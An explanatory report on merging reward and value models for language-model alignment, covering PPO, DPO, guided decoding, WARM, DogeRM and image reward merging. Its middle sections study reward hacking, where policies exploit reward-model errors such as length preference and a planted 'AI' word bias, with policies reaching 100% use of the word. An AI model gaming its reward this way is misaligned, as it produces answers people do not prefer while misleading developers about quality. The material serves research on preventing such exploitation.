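# Merging reward models and value models for language model alignment

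## What reward models, value models and weight merging are

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people would prefer. A value model predicts that number from a partly written answer. After pre-training, a language model only continues text. Developers use reward models and value models to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids doing harm. Weight merging turns several networks of the same architecture into one by averaging their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, or combining them in some other way. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) contrasts merging with ensembling, which runs every network and combines their outputs. A merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original networks.

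The saving matters because people rarely want just one thing from an assistant. Suppose a company judges its assistant on helpfulness and harmlessness, with a separate scorer for each. A user asks what to mix to clean a filthy bathroom. A helpful answer names products and amounts, and a harmless one avoids combining bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. A good answer can do both here, but when a user asks for something dangerous, the objectives conflict and somebody has to decide which takes priority. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT project faced this conflict and put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

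### From demonstrations to a reward model

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer adjusts the pre-trained model until it gives those answers a higher probability. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the loss adds up over tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$, in the notation of *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), it is

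$$-\sum_i \log \pi_{\text{sft}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is the model under training and $y_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. The InstructGPT team used about 13,000 training prompts for this step.

A demonstration shows one good answer but not how much worse the alternatives are. For that, the team asked its labelers to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The reward model learns from the pairs in each ranking, which number six for four answers and thirty-six for nine. To build the model, the team took the fine-tuned language model and removed its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token. They then trained the rest to output a single number. The layer that produces this number is called the scalar head. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, calls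 it a "value head", although in a reward model it scores a finished answer.

The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

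For a labeled pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Say the harmlessness model gives 2.0 to an answer that warns against ammonia and 0.5 to one that doesn't. The gap of 1.5 implies an 82% chance that a labeler prefers the warning. If the labeler prefers it, the loss is 0.20. If the labeler picks the other answer, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the two scores toward each other.

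A reward model's predictions and loss depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither. This is why the InstructGPT team could shift its reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes that reward models trained under different settings can also have very different output ranges. This makes it harder to combine a helpfulness score with a harmlessness score, because in an equally weighted average, a model whose scores range over twenty points will have far more influence than one whose scores range over two.

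Reward models are also fairly inaccurate. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two open reward models that agree with the human choice on about 73% of test pairs for helpfulness and 74% for harmlessness. InstructGPT's human labelers also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, though on different data.

### Tuning the assistant with PPO or DPO

With a reward model in hand, the developer can tune the assistant itself. Researchers call the language model a policy in this setting, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever picks the next action, here the next token. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO): the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, normally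 the supervised fine-tuned model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right].$$

The average of the log-ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If tuning has made each token of a 200-token answer about 10% more probable than it was under the reference policy, the log-ratio is about 19. With $\beta = 0.05$, the default in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the penalty is a little under 1, so a reward of 3 falls to roughly 2.

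Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and a policy free to drift tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Their own method, DPO, keeps the penalty and drops the separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Solve that for the reward, and $r$ equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry loss looks only at gaps between answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

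$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The developer trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, and the log-ratio between the tuned policy and the reference policy acts as an implicit reward. Researchers also compute this log-ratio on partial answers and use it as an implicit value model.

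### The value of an unfinished answer

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, give no reward to any token before the end of the answer. They define the value of an unfinished answer as the reward that the finished one will earn on average if a given language model $\pi$ writes the rest:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big].$$

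Back to the bathroom, with invented numbers. The assistant has written "Mix the bleach with", and only two next words are in play.

| Next word | Probability | Harmlessness reward of the finished answer |
|---|---|---|
| water | 0.7 | 1 |
| ammonia | 0.3 | −3 |

The value of the four words is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-3) = -0.2$. A harmlessness reward model that scores the same words as a complete answer might well return 0.4, because they contain nothing harmful so far. The model was trained only on pairs of finished answers, so its score carries little information about what comes next.

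The value also depends on which model finishes the sentence. With a more careful assistant that writes "ammonia" only 5% of the time, the same four words would have a value of 0.8. A value model's estimates therefore strictly apply only to the language model whose continuations it learned from, but Mudgal and colleagues found that theirs still helped when they applied it to a language model that had played no part in its training.

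A value model typically has the same architecture as a reward model, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, except that its head outputs a number at any token of the answer. PPO needs a value model during training to tell whether an answer is going better or worse than expected, and the InstructGPT team initialised theirs from the reward model's weights. Researchers can also train an explicit value regressor, which is a value model fitted to predict the final reward from every prefix of an answer, for use after the language model has been trained.

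Its main use after training is guided decoding, in which a second model changes the next-token choices of a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The language model under guidance is the steered model. For each candidate token $z$, the rule is

$$P(z \mid x, y_{\le t}) \;\propto\; \pi(z \mid x, y_{\le t}) \cdot \exp\big(\lambda\, V(x, y_{\le t}, z)\big),$$

that is, the token's original probability times the exponential of guidance strength times value. At a strength $\lambda$ of 1, "water" gets $0.7 \times e^{1} \approx 1.90$ and "ammonia" gets $0.3 \times e^{-3} \approx 0.015$. Divide both by their sum, and the probability of "ammonia" has dropped from 30% to 0.8%. At a strength of 0.1 it drops only to 22%, and at zero the steered model writes as it would have anyway.

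Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is the unique best trade-off, at each token, between expected value and KL divergence from the steered model. The rule therefore serves much the same goal as PPO without changing the steered model, though they concede that optimizing token by token is more restrictive than optimizing over whole answers. Xie and colleagues pick the token for which the same product is highest. They also note that guidance can only re-weight the steered model's options, so even a perfect value model helps little if all the likely next tokens are poor.

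### Averaging weights

Two networks with the same architecture have weights that correspond one to one, and merging works on those pairs before anyone runs the model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a helpfulness scorer and a harmlessness scorer from the same checkpoint, the starting model. One particular weight is 1.0 in the starting model, 1.4 in the helpfulness scorer and 0.9 in the harmlessness scorer. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the change that fine-tuning makes, taken over all the weights at once, a task vector:

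$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{start}}.$$

For this weight, the task vector entries are +0.4 and −0.1. Linear merging takes a weighted average of the fine-tuned weights, with non-negative coefficients that sum to one. Equal coefficients give 1.15, which is also the starting weight plus half of each entry.

Extrapolation gives at least one model a negative coefficient, which takes the result outside the region between the models. To move the merged scorer 50% farther from the starting model, the developer computes $1.5 \times 1.15 - 0.5 \times 1.0 = 1.225$. Linear merging and extrapolation both fit the formula in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), $\theta_{\text{start}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$, where the multipliers $\lambda_i$ can be any real numbers. The starting model's coefficient is one minus the sum of the multipliers, so adding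 two full task vectors gives it a coefficient of −1.

Such arithmetic can work well. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still fit ordinary text almost as well. When they added task vectors from eight image-classification tasks, the best merged model kept 91.2% of the accuracy of eight separately fine-tuned models. But they chose tasks for which fine-tuning adds no new layer. Where it does add one, they suggest merging only the shared weights, but they did not test this. Reward models and explicit value regressors do get a new layer, the scalar head, so anyone who merges them must decide how to handle the heads.

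In papers on merging, "base model" often means the checkpoint before fine-tuning. In papers on guided decoding, it means the frozen language model that a value model adjusts. This report calls the first the "starting model" and the second the "steered model". A single checkpoint can be both, for instance when a developer fine-tunes value regressors from the supervised fine-tuned assistant and then uses them to guide that same assistant.

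A merged scorer's output can differ from the average of its ingredients' scores. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another. If one copy has weights 1 and 3 and another has weights 3 and 1, both return 3 for an input of 1. Prediction ensembling, which runs both copies and averages their outputs, also gives 3. Merging averages the weights to 2 and 2, so the merged network returns 4. Real networks have many layers in which such differences can build up, so whether a weight average works at all has to be tested experimentally.

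To test two models for linear mode connectivity, researchers evaluate models at points along the straight line between their weights, $(1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The two models are linearly mode connected if the models on the line do at least as well as the linear interpolation of the two endpoint scores. If the endpoints score 2 and 1, the midpoint must score at least 1.5. Song and Zheng require only that no point on the line be noticeably worse than the worse endpoint, so a midpoint score of 1 would pass.

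Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, ran the test on image classifiers. They made two copies of a network with random weights, trained both on the same task with the data in different orders, and measured how far the error on the line between their weights rose above the average error of the two ends. For every network but the smallest, it rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies had started with identical weights. Then they trained the network for a while before copying it. The error stayed nearly flat along the line between the finished copies when they copied a small classifier (ResNet-20) after 3% of training, or a larger one (ResNet-50) after about 20%. The copies seem to need a shared starting point that has already learned something, which pre-training provides. *What is being transferred in transfer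 learning?* (2020) reports generally no drop in performance along the line between two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights.

Song and Zheng offer two explanations. First, fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so models fine-tuned from the same starting model stay close together in the same low-loss region. Second, they note that for a smooth loss, the loss at the midpoint between two models' weights exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most $\tfrac{L}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$, where $L$ bounds how sharply the loss curves. Halving the distance between the models therefore reduces this bound to a quarter.

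The other explanation concerns the order of hidden units, the intermediate quantities that a layer computes. A developer can shuffle a layer's units, along with their connections, without changing the function the network computes. One scorer might detect insults in unit 1 and dangerous instructions in unit 2, while an independently trained scorer does the reverse. Averaging their weights would mix the two detectors in each unit. A network with just two hidden layers of ten units has more than 13 trillion equivalent orderings, and nothing makes independent training runs arrive at the same one. Fine-tuning from a shared starting model keeps the order set in pre-training. A plain average of independently trained networks' weights usually fails, but matching up their units before averaging can repair much of the damage.

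### Preference weights and how researchers score the results

Some researchers average reward models that all learned the same preferences, hoping to get a more robust reward model. When each model represents a different objective, the merging coefficients can also reflect a user's preferences. The user sets preference weights, which specify how much each objective counts, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The simplest scheme uses these weights as the merging coefficients, so a user can change the balance and get a new averaged model without retraining.

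A method of this kind has to do well across the whole range of settings. Here are invented results for three settings, each averaged over many test prompts.

| Preference weights (helpful, harmless) | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 3 |

None of these results beats another on both objectives, so all three lie on the Pareto front. A result is on the front if no other available result is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A result of 1.5 on both objectives would not be on the front, because the middle row is better on both.

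Hypervolume measures how far out the front lies. Each result forms the corner of a rectangle whose opposite corner is a reference point worse than every result. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With the reference point at zero on both objectives, the hypervolume here is 6. If the middle result improved to 2.5 on both objectives, the hypervolume would grow to 7.25. Moving the reference point to −1 on both objectives would instead raise the hypervolume of the original three results to 13. Hypervolumes can therefore be compared only when the reward models and the reference point are the same.

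The controllability score, as Xie and colleagues define it, measures whether the results follow the user's settings. It is the share of output pairs in which, for every objective, the output with the higher preference weight also has the higher reward. All three pairs in the table meet this condition, so the score is 1. Swapping the results of the first two rows leaves the hypervolume at 6, because the same points are on the front. But the score falls to two thirds, because a user who moves between those two settings to get more helpfulness gets less. Halving every reward instead keeps the score at 1 but shrinks the hypervolume to 1.5.

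The two measures also rank methods differently in real results. Xie and colleagues compare Rewarded Soups, which merges policies each trained on a single reward, with their own variant, Bone Soup, which merges policies trained on mixtures of the rewards. On the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, they report a hypervolume of 6.053 and a controllability score of 1.000 for Rewarded Soups, and 6.873 and 0.964 for Bone Soup. Eleven preference settings make 55 pairs, so a score of 0.964 means two pairs are in the wrong order. A tiny reversal lowers the score as much as a large one.

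## The case for averaging reward models trained on the same preferences

Merging can help even when there is only one objective. If a developer trains the same reward model five times with slightly different settings, the five copies will make somewhat different mistakes. Averaging their weights might cancel some of those mistakes. In *WARM* (weight averaged reward models), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind made the first full case for doing this.

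### Reward hacking and its causes

WARM is meant to reduce reward hacking, which happens when a policy learns to write answers that score highly with the reward model but people don't prefer. For example, if a reward model slightly overrates long summaries, reinforcement learning will push the policy toward longer ones. At first the reward and the quality of the answers usually rise together, but later the reward keeps rising while the quality falls. A developer who watches only the reward can't tell when to stop training.

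Ramé and colleagues trace this to two weaknesses of reward models. The first is distribution shift, which arises because a reward model learns from a fixed set of answers collected before reinforcement learning starts. As training changes the policy, its answers look less like that set, and cues that happened to work on the old answers may fail on the new ones. Reward models can also give more extreme scores to unfamiliar text, which pulls the policy even farther from the data. The KL penalty slows this drift, but too strong a penalty also stops the policy from improving.

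The other weakness comes from inconsistent labels. Tired or confused labelers tend to fall back on simple criteria such as length, bullet points or politeness, and they often disagree. A large network can memorise individual wrong labels, and its scores then depend partly on those errors.

Before WARM, researchers used prediction ensembling against reward hacking. It helps, but running several models takes a lot of compute because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy writes. Larger reward models also tend to be better, so a developer who runs ten of them has to use smaller models or much more compute.

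### How WARM works

The developer fine-tunes one pre-trained language model on good answers, then adds a scalar head, a layer that outputs the reward as a single number. Ramé and colleagues first train this head alone while the rest of the network stays frozen, a technique called linear probing. Every reward model then starts with a copy of the same head. With a random head, the early steps of fine-tuning can distort the features the network already has, making it less likely that the finished models can be averaged.

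Next, the developer trains $M$ reward models on the same preference pairs. The runs have to differ, because averaging identical models would achieve nothing. In the team's experiments, each run saw the data in a different order and used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, $4 \times 10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$. The dropout rate, the share of units that training switches off at random, was 5% or 10%. The runs also started from different supervised fine-tuning checkpoints, saved after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps. The team named this use of different checkpoints Baklava, because a diagram of the runs separating from one model and merging again has the pastry's diamond shape.

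Finally, the developer takes a plain average of all the weights:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i.$$

The training runs must differ only modestly, because settings that are too far apart could take the models out of the region where averaging works. Settings that are too similar reduce the benefit. Averaging two checkpoints from a single reward-model run took less compute, but it helped less than averaging separate runs.

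WARM saves compute when the reward model is used, but takes more compute to train because it requires several reward models. For the main experiments, the team trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on summaries from outside the training data, so "WARM with six models" means the average of the six most accurate of those ten. Developers often train several versions anyway to find good hyperparameters, and normally discard all but the best.

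### Why averaging weights might filter out noise

A merged model behaves approximately like an ensemble of the models it averages. Ramé and colleagues argue that it also drops most of what only a few runs have learned, which an ensemble can't do.

The argument uses a simplified reward model with two layers. The lower layer detects features of an answer, and the upper layer weights them. In any one training run, the model either learns to both detect and weight a feature or misses it completely.

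Say there are five runs. All of them learn to check whether a summary mentions the poster's main problem. One run also learns to score summaries higher if they contain the word "honestly", because of a few mislabeled pairs. In that run the detector for the word outputs 1 and its weight is 1, so the word adds 1 to the score. In the other four runs both numbers are 0. An ensemble averages the five scores, so the word adds 0.2. Merging averages the detectors and the weights separately, which makes each 0.2, so the word adds $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Mentioning the main problem adds 1 in both cases.

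More generally, let $p_j$ be the probability that a run learns feature $j$, and let $|z_j|^2$ be the strength of that feature. For an example with label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, the scores approach the following limits as the number of runs grows:

$$r_{\text{ensemble}} \to y\sum_j p_j\,|z_j|^2, \qquad r_{\text{merged}} \to y\sum_j p_j^2\,|z_j|^2.$$

In a network with $L$ layers, the square becomes an $L$-th power. With three layers, "honestly" would add just 0.008.

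Ramé and colleagues also expect the merged reward to be smoother, meaning that a small change to an answer changes its score only slightly. Earlier work on reinforcement learning links this smoothness to stable training.

The derivation makes the strong assumption that features are entirely separate from one another. It also assumes that each run learns a feature completely or not at all, which is rare in real fine-tuning. The squaring weakens useful features too. If only one run in five learns to detect a subtle sign of a factual error, merging nearly erases that feature. Averaging weights is therefore a good filter only when the features that most runs learn are mostly the right ones.

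### The summarisation experiments

The team tested WARM on a standard benchmark in which models summarise Reddit posts. The dataset has about 123,000 posts, with candidate summaries by variants of GPT-3. The team used PaLM-L, a large language model, instead of human labellers to choose the better summary in each pair. They presented each pair in both orders so that a summary's position wouldn't affect the result. The reward models were copies of PaLM-XXS, a much smaller model. To test accuracy under distribution shift, the team built another 92,000 pairs from summaries by PaLM-XS models, some of them already tuned with reinforcement learning.

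The reward models were linearly mode connected. On the new summaries, averaging the weights of two models gave higher accuracy than the single models and about the same accuracy as a two-model ensemble. More diverse pairs gained more, but the gains were small, with all accuracies in this test between roughly 75.8% and 76.5%.

To test the argument about noise, the team swapped the labels in 25% of the training pairs and trained new reward models on the result. A model that agrees with a swapped label has probably memorised it, so lower accuracy is better on those pairs. The merged models agreed with fewer swapped labels than the ensembles did. This was the largest difference between the two methods, reaching about six percentage points for some pairs of models. The merged models were also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs. On unseen pairs from the same source,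 they matched the ensembles or did slightly better, and on the new summaries they did better by at most a point or two.

This pattern fits the theory, but merging two models removed only part of the memorisation. In the team's most detailed example, the merged model still agreed with at least about 45% of the swapped labels. A model unaffected by the noise would probably agree with about 23%, since accuracy on unseen pairs was about 77%.

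The next test was best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The team sampled up to 8 summaries per post from a PaLM model and up to 1,000 from T5, an older Google language model. They measured quality with a control reward, the score from a larger reward model that had no part in picking the summaries. This larger model was right on 80.1% of the new pairs. It gave higher scores to summaries picked by an average of two models than to those picked by either model alone or by an ensemble of the two, and an average of six did better still.

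PaLM-L was also used to compare the chosen summaries directly. No other selection method won half of its comparisons against the six-model average, with or without corrupted labels. This is stronger evidence for averaging than WARM's win rate of up to 92.5% against randomly chosen summaries, because single reward models also beat random choice easily.

Best-of-$N$ sampling also showed how hard it is to choose a single reward model. Of the two best single models, the one that was less accurate on new summaries picked better summaries in one test. A developer who averages the two doesn't have to guess which will work better.

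Even with 1,000 candidates, best-of-$N$ sampling stays fairly close to what the language model would write without it. The KL divergence is approximately $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9. Reward hacking appeared in the reinforcement learning runs, where the divergence climbed into the hundreds. When the team trained policies with a single reward model, the control reward rose and then collapsed. With WARM, it rose higher and collapsed later, and averaging six models worked better than averaging two. Averaging all ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the last four models were the least accurate.

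The best KL penalty was also weaker for WARM than for a single reward model, because the policy could move farther from its starting point before it began to exploit the reward model's errors.

After 3,500 training steps, the policy trained with the six-model average beat the original fine-tuned model in 99.8% of comparisons. It won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. This margin is large given that averaging two models changed their accuracy by less than a percentage point. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, so a few bad errors can do far more damage than their share of a fixed test set would suggest.

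There are two reasons for caution about the 79.4%. First, PaLM-L both labeled the training data and judged the results. If it unduly favors a certain style of summary, the reward models could learn the same bias, and PaLM-L would count the result as an improvement. The team acknowledges that human judgments would have been ideal and that it used PaLM-L because it was cheaper. Second, the team ran ensembles of only two models to save compute, so it did not compare the six-model average with a six-model ensemble. The two-model average did beat the two-model ensemble, but all of these results come from small models on one summarization task.

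### Errors that all the models share

Averaging can't remove an error that every run learns, by the same reasoning that explains how it removes noise. Such a feature has $p_j = 1$, so $p_j^2 = 1$ as well. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, WARM "is likely to replicate this tendency."

The reward models can easily share errors, because they all learn from the same preference pairs and inherit the pre-trained model's biases. Real labelers also tend to err in the same direction, for instance by favoring longer or more polite answers. The corrupted-label test swaps a quarter of all labels, which gives the runs no consistent wrong rule to learn, so it covers the easier kind of mistake. *UMM-RM* (2025), which presents a later method that also merges parts of a reward model to counter reward hacking, makes a similar criticism of defenses that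 improve only a single reward model, since that model can still inherit systematic biases.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested WARM on a shared error. They built a preference dataset in which the better answers also tended to contain the word "AI". Only the winning answer contained it in 41% of the pairs, and only the losing answer did in 0.1%. GPT-4.1, which ranked the answers, did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer without it 79.4% of the time when the content was otherwise similar.

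The researchers then trained four kinds of reward model on this dataset: an ordinary one, WARM, and two newer defenses against reward hacking, InfoRM and RRM. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer the reward model can use, so that it keeps mainly what predicts the preference. RRM adds training pairs made with answers to other prompts, which weakens the link between irrelevant features and being preferred. Each reward model scored 1,000 new pairs of answers that were alike except for the word. The researchers also used each one to train a policy with PPO.

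| Reward model | Pairs in which the answer with "AI" scored higher | Highest share of the policy's answers containing "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 100% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

WARM was the most biased of the four, and its policy reached 100% faster than those of the other two defenses. Averaging made the bias more consistent than in an ordinary reward model.

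This may have happened because averaging removed much of the random variation in the scores but left the bonus for the word in place, so the bonus decided more of the comparisons. On average, the ordinary reward model scored answers with the word 0.61 points higher than their counterparts, and WARM scored them 0.64 points higher. But the standard deviation of all the scores was 1.68 for the ordinary model and only 0.97 for WARM. The theory predicts this effect, but Hahm and colleagues didn't test the explanation, and the scores of separately trained reward models are only roughly comparable.

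WARM did better on overall quality. GPT-4.1 preferred its policy's answers to the starting policy's more than 90% of the time, compared with 64% for InfoRM and 70% for RRM. The newer defenses limited the bias partly by limiting how much the policy learned. The PPO results also depend on the starting policy, which wrote better answers when it used the word. As a result, even outside reward models that scored the word negatively in matched pairs selected more answers that contained it. The matched pairs are therefore cleaner evidence against WARM, although they test only one planted bias. In a further test, ordinary reward models learned that bias about as strongly when only 5% of the preference pairs linked the word to quality.

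A developer who knows about a shared bias could correct for it after merging, for example by subtracting a penalty for length from the score, but this can create a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and added a length penalty to the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which did not happen without the penalty. The penalty removed length as a cue the policy could exploit, but the incentive to exploit other cues remained just as strong.

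They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved elsewhere. To tell the difference, developers have to train or select with the corrected reward and then measure several biases in the resulting answers. Ramé and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with their merged models, which gives evidence that a fixed test set can't. But a control reward and a win rate each summarize performance in one number, so a policy could improve on both while becoming wordier or more overconfident.

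*HARVE* (2026) describes a way to correct a finished reward model by editing its head, without further training. The method relies on evidence that cues such as length and polish occupy an identifiable part of the model's internal state, which the edit can target. Across eight open reward models, the edit raised the share of correct preferences by 21.1 percentage points in the targeted categories of a reward-hacking benchmark. Fine-tuning on corrective data, the stronger of the usual remedies, did 13.7 points worse than the edit. A merged reward model also has a head, so a developer could in principle average models first to reduce noise and then edit the head to remove a known bias.

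Another option is to make the errors less alike before merging. Ramé and colleagues suggest combining reward models trained on different datasets, such as labels from different groups of people. If one group favors long answers and another doesn't, the preference for length would no longer appear in every run, and averaging could weaken it. They leave this as a proposal, and it would not help with a bias that all the groups share.

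## The case for merging a reward model with a model that has other skills

Averaging reward models trained on the same comparisons can't add a skill that none of them has, such as checking a proof. Teaching a reward model to check proofs normally takes preference data from people who can tell a correct proof from one that only looks correct, and their time is expensive. But language models that have learned mathematics, programming or image understanding are free to download. A developer might merge one of these with an ordinary reward model to get a reward model with both sets of skills, without new preference data or further training.

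### Adding mathematics and code

In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights. They trained a reward model from it on UltraFeedback, a general dataset in which GPT-4 supplied the preferences. To merge with the reward model, they used MetaMath and MAmmoTH, two open models that other teams had fine-tuned from Llama 2 on math problems. They also fine-tuned a programming model themselves, because they found no open one with a well-documented training process.

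Apart from the output layer and a few tokens, the reward model and the domain model have the same structure, so the merge goes part by part:

1. **Transformer layers.** These do most of the computation. Each merged weight is a weighted average, $\lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}$.
2. **Embeddings.** An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's input. If both models have a token, its merged embedding is the same weighted average. If only one model has it, the developer copies that model's embedding.
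3. **Output layer.** Only the reward model has a scalar head, so there is nothing to average. The developer keeps that head unchanged and discards the domain model's output layer.

For example, four weights might all equal 1.0 in Llama 2. Reward training changes them to 1.8, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.2, and math training changes them to 1.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 1.4. Lin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.35 in their main experiments, so the first merged weight is $0.35 \times 1.1 + 0.65 \times 1.8 = 1.555$. The others are 0.96, 0.995 and 1.27. The merged model keeps 65% of every change from reward training and adds 35% of every change from math training. These scaled changes almost cancel on the second weight.

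This procedure should work if the reward head already responds to some general sign of a good answer and the math model's layers make that sign more accurate for math. The merged model is never trained to score correct algebra higher.

Lin and colleagues ran three kinds of test. RewardBench and Auto-J Eval are sets of answer pairs with a known winner, and the score is the share of pairs the reward model gets right. In the best-of-16 test, a Llama 2 chat model wrote the candidate answers. GSM8K, in the last column, is a set of grade-school math problems.

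| Reward model | RewardBench math | RewardBench code | RewardBench hard chat | RewardBench safety | Auto-J math | Auto-J code | GSM8K, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 84.4 | 76.2 | 35.3 |
| + MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 40.7 |
| + MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 40.5 |
| + programming model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 87.5 | 82.1 | – |

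The gains on RewardBench math were even larger for a second reward model built on Mistral, another open language model. Merging it with a math model raised its score from 55.0% to 85.0%. But RewardBench may overstate the benefit of merging. In its math pairs, the winner is a reference solution and the loser is a wrong solution by GPT-4, so a scorer can do well just by recognizing the style of reference solutions, which a math model has probably seen often. In best-of-16 sampling, one model writes all the candidates, so style is less of a clue. The gains there were about 5 points for Llama 2 and 2.4 for Mistral, which is better evidence that merging helps the scorer tell right answers from wrong ones.

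The Auto-J math result is weak evidence. The scores of 84.4% and 87.5% match 27 and 28 correct out of 32, so if the test has 32 math pairs, the gain is one pair.

Lin and colleagues also say that each domain model helps most in its own domain. This holds for math on RewardBench, but merging with MetaMath improved the code score more than merging with the programming model did. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, merging with the programming model left best-of-16 accuracy at 17.2%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small gain that even perfect selection would have brought. They had the chat model write these programs at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the sixteen attempts nearly alike.

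Merging changed which answer the reward model scored higher on some individual problems. One RewardBench problem is to calculate how many times to lower a bucket to empty several wells. The correct program rounds the number for each well up, and the wrong one rounds it down. The original reward model scored the wrong program higher, while the merged model scored the correct one higher. The reverse happened on four programming problems, including one about the derivative of a polynomial.

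Choosing $\lambda$ takes a small set of labeled pairs from the new domain, so a developer could train the reward model on those pairs instead of merging. Lin and colleagues tried this with the Auto-J code pairs. Accuracy on the training pairs rose from 76.2% to 89.3%, but the RewardBench code score stayed at 78.8%. Merging raised that score to 84.3%.

Accuracy fell when $\lambda$ was large, and the team recommends values between 0.2 and 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$ the reward head would sit on top of the unmodified math model, whose internal states it was never trained on. A merge of three models, with coefficients of 0.2 for MAmmoTH, 0.2 for the programming model and 0.6 for the reward model, reached 85.2% on math and 83.0% on code, so the two domains interfered little with each other.

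The merged models did slightly worse on hard chat questions and on safety. The original reward model scored below 50% on both, which is worse than guessing, so these results are weak evidence of what merging would do to a good safety scorer. With Mistral, the safety score also fell, but the hard chat score rose. Lin and colleagues did not train a policy with any of their merged models, so they have no evidence on reward hacking.

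### Adding images

The same four researchers then tried to make a reward model that can judge answers about images, in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025). A text reward model can't check a claim about a picture. In one of their examples, the question is what is still on a tray. The correct answer lists two portions of fries, and the wrong one lists two hot dogs and some fries. Tulu-2.5-RM, an open text reward model, scored the correct answer at 0.57 and the wrong one at 1.21. After merging by task arithmetic, the correct answer scored 2.47 and the wrong one 0.55.

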